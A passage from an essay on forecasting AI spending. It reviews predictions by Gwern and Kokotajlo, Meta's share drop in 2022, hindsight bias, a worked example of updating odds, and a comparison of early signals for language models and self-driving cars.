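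### What only the forecasters of 2022 knew

Technology shares fell sharply in 2022, too late to affect Carey's forecast or Lohn and Musser's, but investors' mood gave later forecasters a reason for caution. In May, Gwern (2022) wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that venture capital investment was "shutting down for a while" and congratulated Anthropic on having raised money in time. He saw no good reason for a company as rich as Google to cut its AI research, though he thought it might do so anyway. He argued that a delay caused by reduced funding wouldn't matter much, because developers could catch up later using better chips.

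He expected $10 million training runs to become increasingly ordinary within two years, but by then the leading runs cost more than ten times as much. He also thought the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He has since called this his "most important wrong prediction", because the success of ChatGPT frightened them into releasing their own. He thinks nobody could have predicted such a moment.

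The scale and date of ChatGPT's success were hard to predict, since OpenAI's own staff got them wrong. The kind of product was easier to predict, and Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that people would pay for chatbots in 2022 because they were fun.

The most discouraging news for anyone forecasting higher capital spending came from Meta. Its shares lost about a quarter of their value on 27 October 2022, after it reported lower profits and said it would spend more in 2023. Shareholders objected to its spending on virtual reality as well as on data centres. The XPT's participants made the last changes to their forecasts four days later, when they had just seen investors punish Meta for spending heavily.

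The inference was correct for 2023, because Meta gave up its plan and spent less, but Meta then raised its spending sharply in 2024 and 2025. Shareholders' anger was therefore a fair reason to lower a forecast for the next year or two, but a poor reason to expect low spending in 2050, because investors had objected to spending without visible returns and could change their minds as soon as they saw some.

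### Would the same signals have predicted other booms?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning how something turned out, how likely it had looked beforehand. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to find the ending it had heard more likely, even when he asked people to judge as if they didn't know it. Readers who know about ChatGPT will likewise find it easy to see the GPT-3 interface as the start of something large.

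One protection is to ask how often the same signal appears when no boom follows:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if a boom is coming ÷ chance of the signal if none is)

In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance of a surge in AI spending, then sees a signal that appears before 80 per cent of booms and in 40 per cent of cases where no boom follows. Because the signal is twice as common before booms, it doubles the odds and raises the chance to 18 per cent. Even an impressive signal should leave the chance at 10 per cent if it is equally common in both cases.

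Self-driving cars are a useful comparison, because they attracted large sums well before 2022 and had produced very little revenue by then.

| Kind of signal | Large language models | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Confident insiders | Brockman in 2018, Altman in 2019 | Brockman, in the same testimony |
| Investment before profits | $1 billion for OpenAI, $124 million for Anthropic | funding rounds of about $2 billion for Alphabet's Waymo |
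| First paying customers | users of the GPT-3 interface | passengers of a small taxi service in Arizona |
| Formula linking compute to performance | the scaling laws | none as widely accepted |
| Cost of a mistake | the user corrects a sentence | somebody may die |

Both language models and self-driving cars had confident insiders, early investment and a few paying customers, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict which industry would grow quickly. By these measures, self-driving cars looked at least as promising. Waymo has since expanded its driverless taxi service, but an investor who relied on these signals in 2018 would have been years too early, and could have lost as much money as if they had been wrong. Kokotajlo saw the resemblance and wrote that the excitement of 2023 would be "like self-driving cars and drone delivery all over again".

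The scaling laws and the minor consequences of mistakes separate language models from self-driving cars, and forecasters could have known about both in 2020. A commenter under Jones's post explained that driving is "very unforgiving of mistakes", while people can easily fix bad text. A language model could therefore earn money while it was still unreliable, and its developer could use the income to improve it, whereas a self-driving car had to be almost perfect before it could carry passengers without a safety driver.

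The signals were also less independent than they look in a long list. OpenAI or its staff produced the 2018 testimony, the 2019 statements, the scaling laws, GPT-3, its paid interface and Codex, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. If six independent signals each doubled the odds, the 10 per cent chance in the example would rise to 88 per cent. If all six reflected the same company's beliefs and so were worth only two independent signals, the chance would rise to 31 per cent.

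These signals could also mislead. Brockman knew about the steep compute curve and had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but he predicted five years of growth at a rate that was about to fall sharply. Jones knew about GPT-3 and the technology companies' budgets, but expected within months what took years. Gwern and Kokotajlo are remembered partly because events favoured them, and each also made a prediction that would have misled an investor. Collier notes that few people were making forecasts like Kokotajlo's in 2021.

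Someone reading the evidence fairly at the end of 2021 would have given a surge a substantial chance, perhaps one in four, but would not have thought it the most likely outcome. A low central forecast was therefore defensible. A range that excluded a $100 million training run within a few years was much harder to defend, since Gwern had published that figure in 2020 and Microsoft alone had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI.
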